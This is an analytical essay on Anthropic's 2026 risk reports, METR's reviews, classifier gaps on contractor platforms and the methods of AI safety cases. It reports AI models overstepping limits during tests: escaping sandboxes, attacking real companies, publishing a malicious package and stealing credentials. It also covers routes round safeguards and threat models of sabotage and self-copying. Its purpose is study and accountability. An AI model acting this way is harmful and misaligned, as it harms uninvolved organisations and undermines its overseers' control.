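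A leak might also come from a customer who is exempt from the classifiers. Anthropic vets people who have legitimate reasons to ask questions that the classifiers block, then exempts them. One life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, a few hundred other users had them, and a version for the US government runs without the classifiers on classified networks. Anthropic called misuse of an exemption unlikely "though not implausible" and expected to grant more exemptions. Since November 2025, it has exempted only those employees of large organisations who need it, rather than the whole organisation.

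The whole argument depends on a novice needing dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic conceded that someone might get enough from a single session by asking for a detailed plan and then working without the model. It thought its safeguards would still help, since they are also meant to block brief requests, but it was less confident in them here.

A footnote covered a more basic failure, in which the classifiers that screen answers stop working and the model answers harmful questions as a result. Anthropic would treat this as somewhat worse than a period with a universal jailbreak available, but it expected such events to be rare. In August, the company disclosed the eleven-month gap on its contractors' platforms and downgraded its February verdict, as Constantin reported. Accurate bounty evidence could still miss a failure of this kind, because bounty hunters test only the systems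 that Anthropic gives them.

### METR's review of the research section

In the section on automated research, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was far from able to take over the work of the company's researchers, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was therefore very low. The worry is that an AI system that does most AI research could speed up progress so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries or people lose control of the technology.

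Anthropic judged that its models were below the threshold at which the policy required an outside review, but it asked METR for one anyway. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not show it.

Most of the usual tests were no longer informative. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, just above 0.6, the highest score at which Anthropic would still consider a model clearly below an entry-level researcher. So Anthropic relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the supporting software. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

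METR objected mainly to the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 1%, although 45% is far from "very low".

The survey was also biased towards reassuring answers. Its introduction described it as one of the main inputs on whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and a table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic contacted five employees whose initial answers implied more risk to discuss those answers, but did not select others for follow-up. METR had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Based on its earlier trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

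A second objection concerned the threat model. Anthropic had set out to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that progress could speed up dramatically well before full automation, for instance if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. Surveyed employees gave some reason to take this seriously. They estimated that the model made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median estimate of 100%.

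METR also wanted an explicit argument for using AI research as an early warning for other fields. It thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would be automated first, but the report did not compare AI research with fields such as weapons research or cybersecurity.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Did METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
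| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

METR accepted the conclusion mostly because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. Anthropic did not yet have the evidence from those months of use in February. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating.

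The next assessment can't rely on public experience with Opus 4.6 if it covers a model that Anthropic has not released, and the same survey would have the same flaws if repeated. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either a "very unlikely" option below 1% or a free choice of percentage. It also suggested tracking figures that might give earlier warning, such as research spending and the efficiency of training methods.

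### What changed between the two versions

METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. The original covered the risk report as it stood that day. In the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections, so it dropped two of its criticisms.

The more serious criticism concerned the claim that none of the 16 employees thought the model met the threshold. Anthropic had told METR privately that one of the five people it contacted never answered the question directly, because they had been "clearly answering something different". The company had counted this person as a no. In fact, fifteen employees put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no answer. The other criticism was that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software, but the report left out that word and so slightly overstated the result.

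Neither correction affected the rating, and METR's objections to the survey and the threat model appear in both versions. In its introduction to the two documents, METR recommends the original because it describes what Anthropic had published. The updated version's summary states that METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence, so someone who read only that summary would not know that METR had found a miscounted answer.

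The mistake was small, but it's still a useful example of how a correction happens. Nobody outside the company could have found it from the published text, which looked complete. METR learned of it because Anthropic shared details about the follow-ups during the review.

The review took 52 days from its official start on 6 March to the final versions. By then, Anthropic's most capable system was Claude Mythos Preview, and METR notes that neither the report nor its review applies to it. The policy's 30-day target for required reviews would help, but probably not enough for a company that releases models this quickly.

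Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions. METR wants to move towards an arrangement that lets a company remove sensitive information but not stop a review. Even an unused veto matters, because readers never see the reviews that a company blocks. In this case, however, Anthropic let METR say publicly from the start that a review was under way.

### Reviews of the August report

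METR later reviewed two sections of the August report under different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight because they relied only on the internal version of the report. As before, Anthropic had a veto and the right to redact but made no redactions.

For its November review of the research section, METR had much more access, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review nearly four months after the coverage date.

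Greater access for outside reviewers led to more secrecy about their evidence. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what is speeding up Anthropic's AI R&D would show other developers how to go faster.

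Under version 3.4, the threshold can be crossed if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration is likely. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the assessment that the threshold "has already been crossed".

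If Anthropic agreed, any significantly redacted risk report on those models would need outside review. McCandlish promised the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands under its policy.

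## Summer and autumn 2026: assessments revised after incidents and new findings

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised two ratings from February. The rating for chemical and biological weapons rose after the company found a safeguard missing from part of its own operation. The rating for misalignment rose after Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during safety tests, which made the company less sure of an argument it still thought was probably right. Anthropic discovered the break-ins only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident.

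### The contractors' platforms

AI companies pay people to rate and compare a model's answers, then use the ratings in training. Anthropic's contractors do this on what the company calls human feedback platforms. Anthropic first released models with biological classifiers in May 2025, but the classifiers did not screen traffic on those platforms until April 2026. Constantin, who went through the report's figures, estimates that roughly 50,000 people had access. They produced about 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,660 each. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models, which would be far more useful to an attacker than rating a fixed set of answers.

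Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that before April an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough.

Anthropic's February report considered attackers who find or buy a jailbreak, steal the model, or misuse a customer's exemption from the classifiers, but not attackers who apply for a job. Anthropic later wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", meaning a place where someone could reach the models and do harm. In the bioweapon example, the safeguard claim would have been false for 50,000 people even if every bounty result behind it had been accurate.

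### Searching the old conversations

The setting that turned off the classifiers had also turned off their logs, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent on the platforms during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Origin of the transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
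|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have been for either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

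This is more reassuring about the 62 transcripts, which staff read in full, than about the red-teamers. By the rule of three, finding nothing in 30 of the red-teamers' 378 transcripts is compatible with a rate of up to 10%, or nearly 40 transcripts. Reading the rest might not settle the matter, because an attacker who had taken a red-teaming job would ask the same forbidden questions as an honest colleague. Anthropic had just conceded that such a job was a plausible way to gain access. Telling an attacker from an honest red-teamer would require other evidence, such as whether someone kept asking about one pathogen after finishing the assignment.

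The length of the conversations is also weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic's threat model describes a novice who needs dozens of answers over weeks, and a contractor could have collected those in many short conversations. Searching the transcripts one at a time could miss this pattern, which might show up if they were grouped by person.

Anthropic could use the red-teaming transcripts to measure how well the search worked. It knows which contractors were told to ask forbidden questions, so it could count how many of their transcripts the search failed to flag. Without this figure, nobody can say how many dangerous conversations a search of 133 million exchanges would miss.

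Few people are inclined to attack, which is another reason to think serious misuse was unlikely. In Righetti's model of an engineered epidemic, the group most inclined to attack produces 0.3 attempts a year for every million people able to make the virus. If all 50,000 contractors had been able to make it and as inclined to attack as that group, the expected rate would be 0.015 attempts a year, or about one every 67 years. The rate would be higher if attackers had sought out the job, but they would first have had to learn or guess that the classifiers were off.

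### Correcting the February rating

Anthropic now rates the risk that its models posed in February as "low", although it published a rating of "very low" at the time. It found no misuse, but a risk rating describes how likely harm was with the protections that existed, and a period without a known attack does not show that those protections worked.

Part of the danger from biological misuse in February came from a gap that nobody had noticed, and Anthropic closed that gap in April. Without the correction to the February rating, a reader comparing the two reports would have thought the danger grew between February and August because of something that happened in those months.

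The correction came on 14 August, about four months after the classifiers started running on the platforms. Anthropic's policy did not require it to tell the public sooner. During those months, the February report still contained a rating that the company had reason to doubt.

The same platforms had a second failure. In April 2026, someone outside the company told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. Constantin reports that they used models outside their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without any biological classifiers to block dangerous answers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took a copy of a model or reached customer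 data.

Anthropic said it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. According to Constantin, no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Their silence is only weak evidence that they have no such gaps, since Anthropic also had nothing to report before it checked.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had used a zero-day, a previously unknown software flaw, and then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

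Anthropic started looking for similar cases two days later. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs. On 27 July it tried to contact the three organisations whose systems the models had entered. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had checked 1,000 random transcripts, the chance of finding any of the six would have been about 4%. Finding something this rare takes a full search or an alarm that goes off during the test, and Anthropic had neither until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

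An incident at one company can be evidence about another. Claude had not changed on 21 July, but Anthropic had been assuming that its test environments were sealed, and a competitor had just shown that this assumption could fail. The European Code of Practice lists serious incidents involving a similar model among its examples of reasons to update a report.

OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment, which is evidence about what the models can do. Anthropic's test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, so that failure is evidence about how carefully people had checked the environment. A developer can fix such a connection and still not know whether its models could escape from an isolated environment.

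### Three intrusions

All three of Anthropic's incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. The instructions set no limits on where it could look.

In the first incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four separate runs, when Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company and attacked it instead. The model extracted passwords and other credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's real data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

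Claude Mythos 5 caused the second incident. It found instructions telling the fictional company's new developers to install a Python package that did not exist, so it built a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To open a PyPI account, it needed an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a number, failed, and eventually found an email provider that let it sign up.

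The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware. The hidden code sent that company's credentials back to Mythos 5, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

Early in the run, the model had reasoned that on the real internet this would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation after all, because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates and because the computers gave the year as 2026. The certificates and the date were both genuine, but the model never reconsidered its conclusion.

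In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application using well-known methods. It later found that the computer belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic classed the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had given the models false information and saw no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own. This explanation best fits the research model, which stopped when the evidence changed, and is weakest for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic also accepted that Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed its environment to be.

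Anthropic noted that the newest of the three models behaved best, and that this would fit a pattern of more advanced models responding more appropriately. It cautioned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models faced different scenarios and clues, and the research model had also compromised a real company before it stopped.

On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. An accidental connection may have given the models the opportunity to act in the earlier incidents, but it cannot explain everything the models did.

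Anthropic may have changed its explanation since then. In a list of complaints reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin says the company told Congress the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and later walked this back.

### What changed in the tests

Cyber evaluations run without the classifiers and monitoring that protect released models, because testers want to know what the model can do. Anthropic thinks those safeguards would have blocked all the behaviour it found, but during a test the main protection is the sealed environment. The company had regarded fictional exercises as low-risk because nothing inside them was real. It has since written that an advanced agent can be a substantial threat even in an environment with nothing sensitive in it.

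That changes the threat model. As with the contractors' platforms, the danger came from Anthropic's use of its models for its own work, where it had switched off the protections that its customers encounter. A risk assessment focused on the public product would miss both dangers.

Anthropic resumed testing at the end of August. It planned to improve containment and monitoring, set new rules for outside testers and change the models themselves, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. It also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. OpenAI had published its own account of the Hugging Face incident the week before, with plans for better security and an independent review by METR. Anthropic was still planning its own METR review.

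David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for each major launch, including the system card for GPT-6 Astra, resigned in October. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that AI companies are not being nearly careful enough, and that people need to look past particular rules and laws to the culture behind them.

Robinson was well placed to judge how OpenAI produced its assessments. But he criticized the culture of the whole industry and did not identify a particular rating as wrong, so his criticism is a reason to check OpenAI's assessments but does not show which of them need revision.

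### What the search missed

Anthropic corrected its account six weeks after publishing it. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set of test runs that the July search had missed. These runs also had internet access, and one contained a fourth intrusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, explains that the July search had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts because there were so many to search and the company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

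The fourth intrusion dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic had written that the earliest incidents were from April. The new date means that Anthropic published the ratings in its February risk report without knowing that an early version of Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the report, had already broken into someone else's systems.

Anthropic, not METR, found the missing transcripts, because it had to put together a complete set for someone else to inspect. Similarly, during METR's earlier review of the February report, questions about a staff survey revealed an answer that Anthropic had miscounted.

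Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training records and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude examined these more closely. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four again is a useful check, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would have had only about a 6% chance of catching all four. The check is weaker because the people who designed the search already knew about those incidents and could look for the features they shared. A search for internet access also cannot detect a model that misbehaves entirely within Anthropic's own network.

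Members of the US Congress had been asking about the same problem. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which models and dates the 141,006 runs covered and whether the company could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. These were the right questions, because readers can easily take a report that a search found three incidents to mean that only three occurred, unless the company also explains what it searched and what it left out.

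### Raising a rating because of uncertainty

The August report had a coverage date of 15 July, before Anthropic had discovered any of the intrusions, but it included them anyway. It raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", attributing the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to Constantin.

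This looks contradictory, but it follows from how the argument works. As thezvi sets it out, Anthropic divides the risk into three sources: misalignment it knows about, severe unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across most situations, and severe unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. For each source, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the company's precautions would fail to prevent. In symbols:

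R = Σᵢ pᵢ × hᵢ × uᵢ

Here p is the probability that the misalignment occurs, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the share of that harm that the precautions don't prevent. Anthropic argues in words that the terms of this sum are small, without calculating the sum. For example, it says that "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely".

The sum gives the risk only if the claims are sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 a year if they are sound and 1 in 1,000 if they are not. The overall chance depends on how confident the company is in its argument:

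| Confidence that the argument is sound | Overall chance of catastrophe each year |
|---|---|
| 99% | About 1 in 50,000 |
| 90% | About 1 in 9,200 |

The risk rises more than fivefold even though the argument's own estimate is still 1 in 100,000. An incident can lower confidence in an argument this way without disproving any of its claims. When the estimated risk is extremely small, most of the remaining risk usually comes from the chance that the argument behind the estimate is wrong.

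Anthropic claims that its precautions would probably stop most of the harm, in part because automated monitoring of the models' transcripts would reveal serious misbehaviour. Thezvi objected that the company had not noticed its models hacking real organisations during tests until it looked for such incidents after OpenAI's disclosure. The objection is a good reason to be less confident in the claim, but it does not refute it, because the monitoring in those tests may have differed from the monitoring of ordinary work inside Anthropic.

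The threat model may also explain why the arguments still held after the incidents. According to thezvi, it focuses on models that do harm intentionally and leaves out sloppy work and honest mistakes. A model that attacks a real company because it wrongly concludes the company is fictional may therefore not count as misaligned. Thezvi thinks this is too narrow. He describes most of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack as incidental harm, including damage to the company's training process. He would still call such harm misalignment in a high-stakes setting.

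Thezvi also rejects Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. The company lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, copying itself to outside computers, or poisoning the data used to train later models, and argues that each is unlikely. He objects that Anthropic designed its precautions with these eight in mind, so success against them shows little about whether the precautions would work against a threat nobody has thought of.

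Nevertheless, thezvi agreed that "low" was the right rating, because there was enough uncertainty about the argument as a whole. He added that the old rating of "very low" may never have been justified. Anthropic's eighth claim rates the risk from someone deliberately making a model misaligned as "low", so the total risk cannot be "very low" if it includes that risk.

METR's reviewers examined this section of the report in October. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but kept their conclusions. According to Thezvi's summary, METR questions the method but agrees that the risk is low.

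### Claude's review of the assessment

Anthropic also had a copy of Mythos 5 review the misalignment section. The company gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily hid anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. The model noted its conflict of interest, then called the section candid and largely faithful.

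It also made three criticisms, which Anthropic published:

- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- Anthropic relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but the mechanism had failed repeatedly, and some of the tests had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had removed all mention of an incident that the model judged to be among the most informative about alignment, although a less detailed version could have been published.

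The leak into training data matters because a model that has seen a test in training may pass it without being any safer. Anthropic published the report despite the criticisms, which it called fair. It conceded that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time.

The review also disclosed that raising the rating had been "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have had the final word. Readers can't see the arguments for keeping the rating at "very low", which would have helped them judge what the incidents changed.

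If Mythos 5 were misaligned, it would be a poor judge of its own alignment. The criticisms in its review are still useful because people can check them. Anthropic's staff could look up whether the data mechanism had failed, and they agreed that the criticism was fair. The praise deserves much less weight. The model also had access to internal records, so it could compare the public text with what the company knew, which METR could not do when it reviewed the section from the internal report alone.

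### Model 2 and the thresholds

The August report also revealed an internal system called Model 2, which Axios reported that Anthropic did not plan to release. The company described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On Anthropic's own capability index it scored about 1.5 points higher, with wide error bars. It did better on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, where thezvi gives these scores:

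| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

The August ratings for misalignment and automated research covered Model 2, which had not gone through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release. Less testing is understandable for a model the public will never use, but these two risks arise inside the company, where Model 2 was in use.

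Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Its clearest tests could no longer measure improvements because the models were already scoring near the top. The early warning threshold refers to a doubling, and METR's November review found it plausible that the same models had already crossed it. The amount of information available to an outsider had changed between the two assessments.

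In May, Anthropic changed its novel-weapons threshold from significantly helping attackers to replacing a scarce expert. The report also gave some evidence of this change's effect. According to Constantin, Anthropic wrote that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

This suggests that the change of wording made a practical difference, because significant uplift is close to what the old threshold covered. It does not prove that the models would have crossed the old threshold, which also required a weapon far more harmful than COVID-19. Thezvi accepts that replacing an expert is a reasonable scenario to focus on, but worries about ignoring other ways a model could help.

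He has also stopped reading such thresholds literally. He expects a company to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if the model technically falls short. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about which models to release, given what they knew. But he would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count, and to make some real sacrifices before relaxing a rule that a model is about to trigger.

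## The dispute over what shows that an assessment is still current

Someone who reads a risk assessment four months after publication needs a way to tell whether it still holds. Company policies, laws and research papers point to five possible standards:

- The report is within its date.
- No update trigger has occurred.
- Fresh red-teaming of the deployed system finds nothing that breaks the argument.
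- Staff have rechecked each assumption against live data.
- An outside reviewer with access agrees.

The grouping, and the verdict on each standard, are inferences from the cases already described. The companies involved might dispute them.

### Five standards

A review deadline is the only standard that an outsider can check without the developer's help. It also forces a review when nobody has noticed a problem, which is useful because small changes can add up. A deadline limits how long a mistake can last, but meeting it doesn't show that the assessment is correct. Anthropic's February report was on schedule but left out the contractors' platforms.

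Update triggers let a developer concentrate on events that matter. If a rule names the events in advance, as the European Code of Practice does, the developer can't easily dismiss one later. But a trigger works only if someone notices the event. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's systems in January 2026, and Anthropic found out in August. If four such intrusions happened in a year and the developer had a one-in-ten chance of noticing each, there would be a 66% chance that it noticed none and its assessment still looked current.

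People may also disagree about the number of events. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If he is right, it would be useful to know how many of the 80 led OpenAI to reopen an assessment.

Fresh red-teaming has the advantage that someone is trying to prove the assessment wrong. It tests the system people are using now, against whatever attackers have learned since release. If the red team finds nothing, the result still supports only an upper bound on how often attackers succeed, and only for the part of the system that the team attacked. For example, months of bounties on Anthropic's classifiers provided no evidence about the platforms where the classifiers were switched off.

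The same model can behave very differently under different rules. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, had groups of three AI agents play a game in which each chose how much to pay into a shared fund. Chen changed only the rule for eliminating agents when the fund fell short. Depending on the model, this moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points. The safest rule for one model was the least safe for four others. The game is artificial, but the result is a reason to repeat a red-team test when a developer changes how its agents work together, even if the model stays the same.

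Live data can reveal within hours that a claim no longer holds, and a good system also shows which other claims depend on it. But the developer has to measure the right thing. A count of alerts would have missed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers, and no measurement of the product would show that the developer had worried about the wrong attacker.

An outside reviewer can question the choice of attacker and ask about things the developer left out. For example, METR's questions exposed a miscounted survey answer. But METR reviewed only one section of the February report. A reviewer's agreement can also go out of date, just as the assessment can. Anthropic had a more capable model by the time METR finished its review.

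### Putting a number on confidence

Because the standards fail in different places, a developer can learn more by combining them than by applying one of them repeatedly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence adds to the first:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) ÷ P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂ | E₁)

Here C is the claim, E₁ is the developer's existing evidence, and E₂ is the new evidence. Confidence in the claim rises most when the new evidence would have been unlikely if the claim were false.

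Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is 90% sure its safeguards work after a red team fails to break them. It repeats the same attacks, which would fail 98% of the time even if the safeguards had a serious flaw. When the attacks fail again, its confidence rises only to 90.2%. If it instead checks whether the safeguards are running everywhere, using a check that would miss a serious flaw only 30% of the time, a clean result raises its confidence to 96.8%.

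Barrett and colleagues separate confidence in a claim from the risk the claim describes. They compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and knows that such predictions are right 19 times out of 20. Similarly, a developer can rate a risk "very low" and be only 95% confident in the rating. The distinction mattered in Anthropic's August report, where the company raised its misalignment rating mainly because it had become less sure of its argument.

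To see how confidence adds up, they applied a method called Assurance 2.0, developed by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, to part of a hypothetical safety case about cyberattacks. The developer claims that it could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This breaks down into three steps:

1. Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
2. Staff update the safety case within five days.
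3. The model goes offline within one day of the safety case failing.

The seven-day claim depends on seven parts. Each of the three steps needs evidence and a reason to think the evidence is relevant, and the seventh part is the assumption that there is no delay between steps. With illustrative confidences of 60% to 90% in the parts, multiplying them gives only 17% confidence in the claim. To reach 95%, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every part. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult, and a full safety case has many more parts.

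The same arithmetic suggests how quickly an assessment could become outdated. In the bioweapon example, suppose the developer starts out 99% confident in each of its three claims, and its confidence in each falls by one percentage point a month as attackers learn and tools improve. After six months, no single claim looks bad at 93%, but if the claims are independent, overall confidence has fallen from 97% to 80%. The monthly rate is invented, and nobody has measured a real one.

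Multiplying the confidence levels assumes that the parts are independent, which Barrett and colleagues admit is doubtful when the same team and budget support all three steps. If the seven parts could fail only together, 95% confidence in each would be enough for 95% overall. The method also penalises careful work, because every extra claim a developer writes down lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual adjustments for this, but those bring back the subjective judgement that the numbers were supposed to limit.

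Many safety engineers doubt numerical methods for assessing confidence in safety cases. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, researchers interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain this confidence. Thirteen had negative views of the methods and only one had a positive view. An earlier review by Graydon and Holloway found that such methods could give implausible results and needed more validation before anyone relied on them for critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method first checks that the argument is sound and then makes conservative estimates. But they too say the final figure means little by itself, and recommend using it to compare arguments or decide where more work would help.

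Assurance 2.0 also has a rule for doubts, which it calls defeaters, that doesn't depend on the numbers. When someone raises a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim that relies on that claim count as unsupported until the developer resolves the doubt. Under this rule, Anthropic's February argument about known weapons would have lost its support by April, when the company closed the gap in its classifiers, rather than in August.

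Applied strictly, the rule would leave most assessments unsupported most of the time, since red teams keep finding flaws. Developers therefore need to decide which doubts to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues propose a score that rises with the chance that the doubt is justified and with its effect on overall confidence, and falls with the effort needed to resolve it. In their example, one doubt is that new kinds of attack have gone undetected for weeks in the past, and another is that managers might ignore the shutdown plan under pressure to keep the model running. The first scores 1.38 and the second 0.85, mostly because the first would be easier to investigate.

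A developer can also accept a doubt that it can't remove, after assessing the risk. Barrett and colleagues point out that this is difficult for new kinds of attack. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the developer relies on monitoring to detect them after release, and has to judge how well that monitoring would detect something unknown. They suggest relying more on resilience, which means making sure that society can withstand an attack the developer failed to predict.

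### The critique from safety science

Feakins and two co-authors at the University of York argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. In aerospace or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system, whereas AI researchers mostly use it to justify a release. A jet engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and a test flight is only one check on those decisions. The York researchers think AI developers rely too much on their final tests having found nothing wrong.

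The argument that AI companies should use safety cases rests partly on their use in other industries. If AI developers leave out the methods those industries use, that experience is weak evidence that safety cases will work for AI. Feakins wants developers to keep a log of hazards and record what they did about each one during development, at release and afterwards. Someone responsible for the risk would then accept what remains or spend more on reducing it.

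The cases from 2026 give this critique some support. Anthropic's test intrusions and the gap on its contractors' platforms both arose outside the released product, so a safety case limited to that product would probably have omitted both hazards. A hazard log that covered development might have included them, but only if someone had thought to list them.

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason badly, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins replies that this criticism describes "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case only to confirm what it already believes. In a proper safety case, Feakins argues, the company collects evidence about risks throughout development.

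The reply describes the ideal fairly, but it makes safety cases hard to criticise, because any bad one can be dismissed as improper. The Nimrod's safety case came from an industry with decades of experience, yet it still became a paperwork exercise. Greenblatt's objection could therefore apply to AI companies even if they adopted the full method.

Bowen and colleagues object that a developer can stop testing once it has one convincing safety case. Feakins calls this a misreading of British military practice, in which engineers keep reassessing a system until they retire it. The same misunderstanding could lead a company to treat its assessment as finished at release.

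AI researchers can also point to their own work to answer some of the critique. For example, Clymer and colleagues' safety case continues after the decision to deploy. But it begins late and contains little about the choices that made the model dangerous. Feakins acknowledges that other AI researchers also discuss development, but finds those discussions brief.

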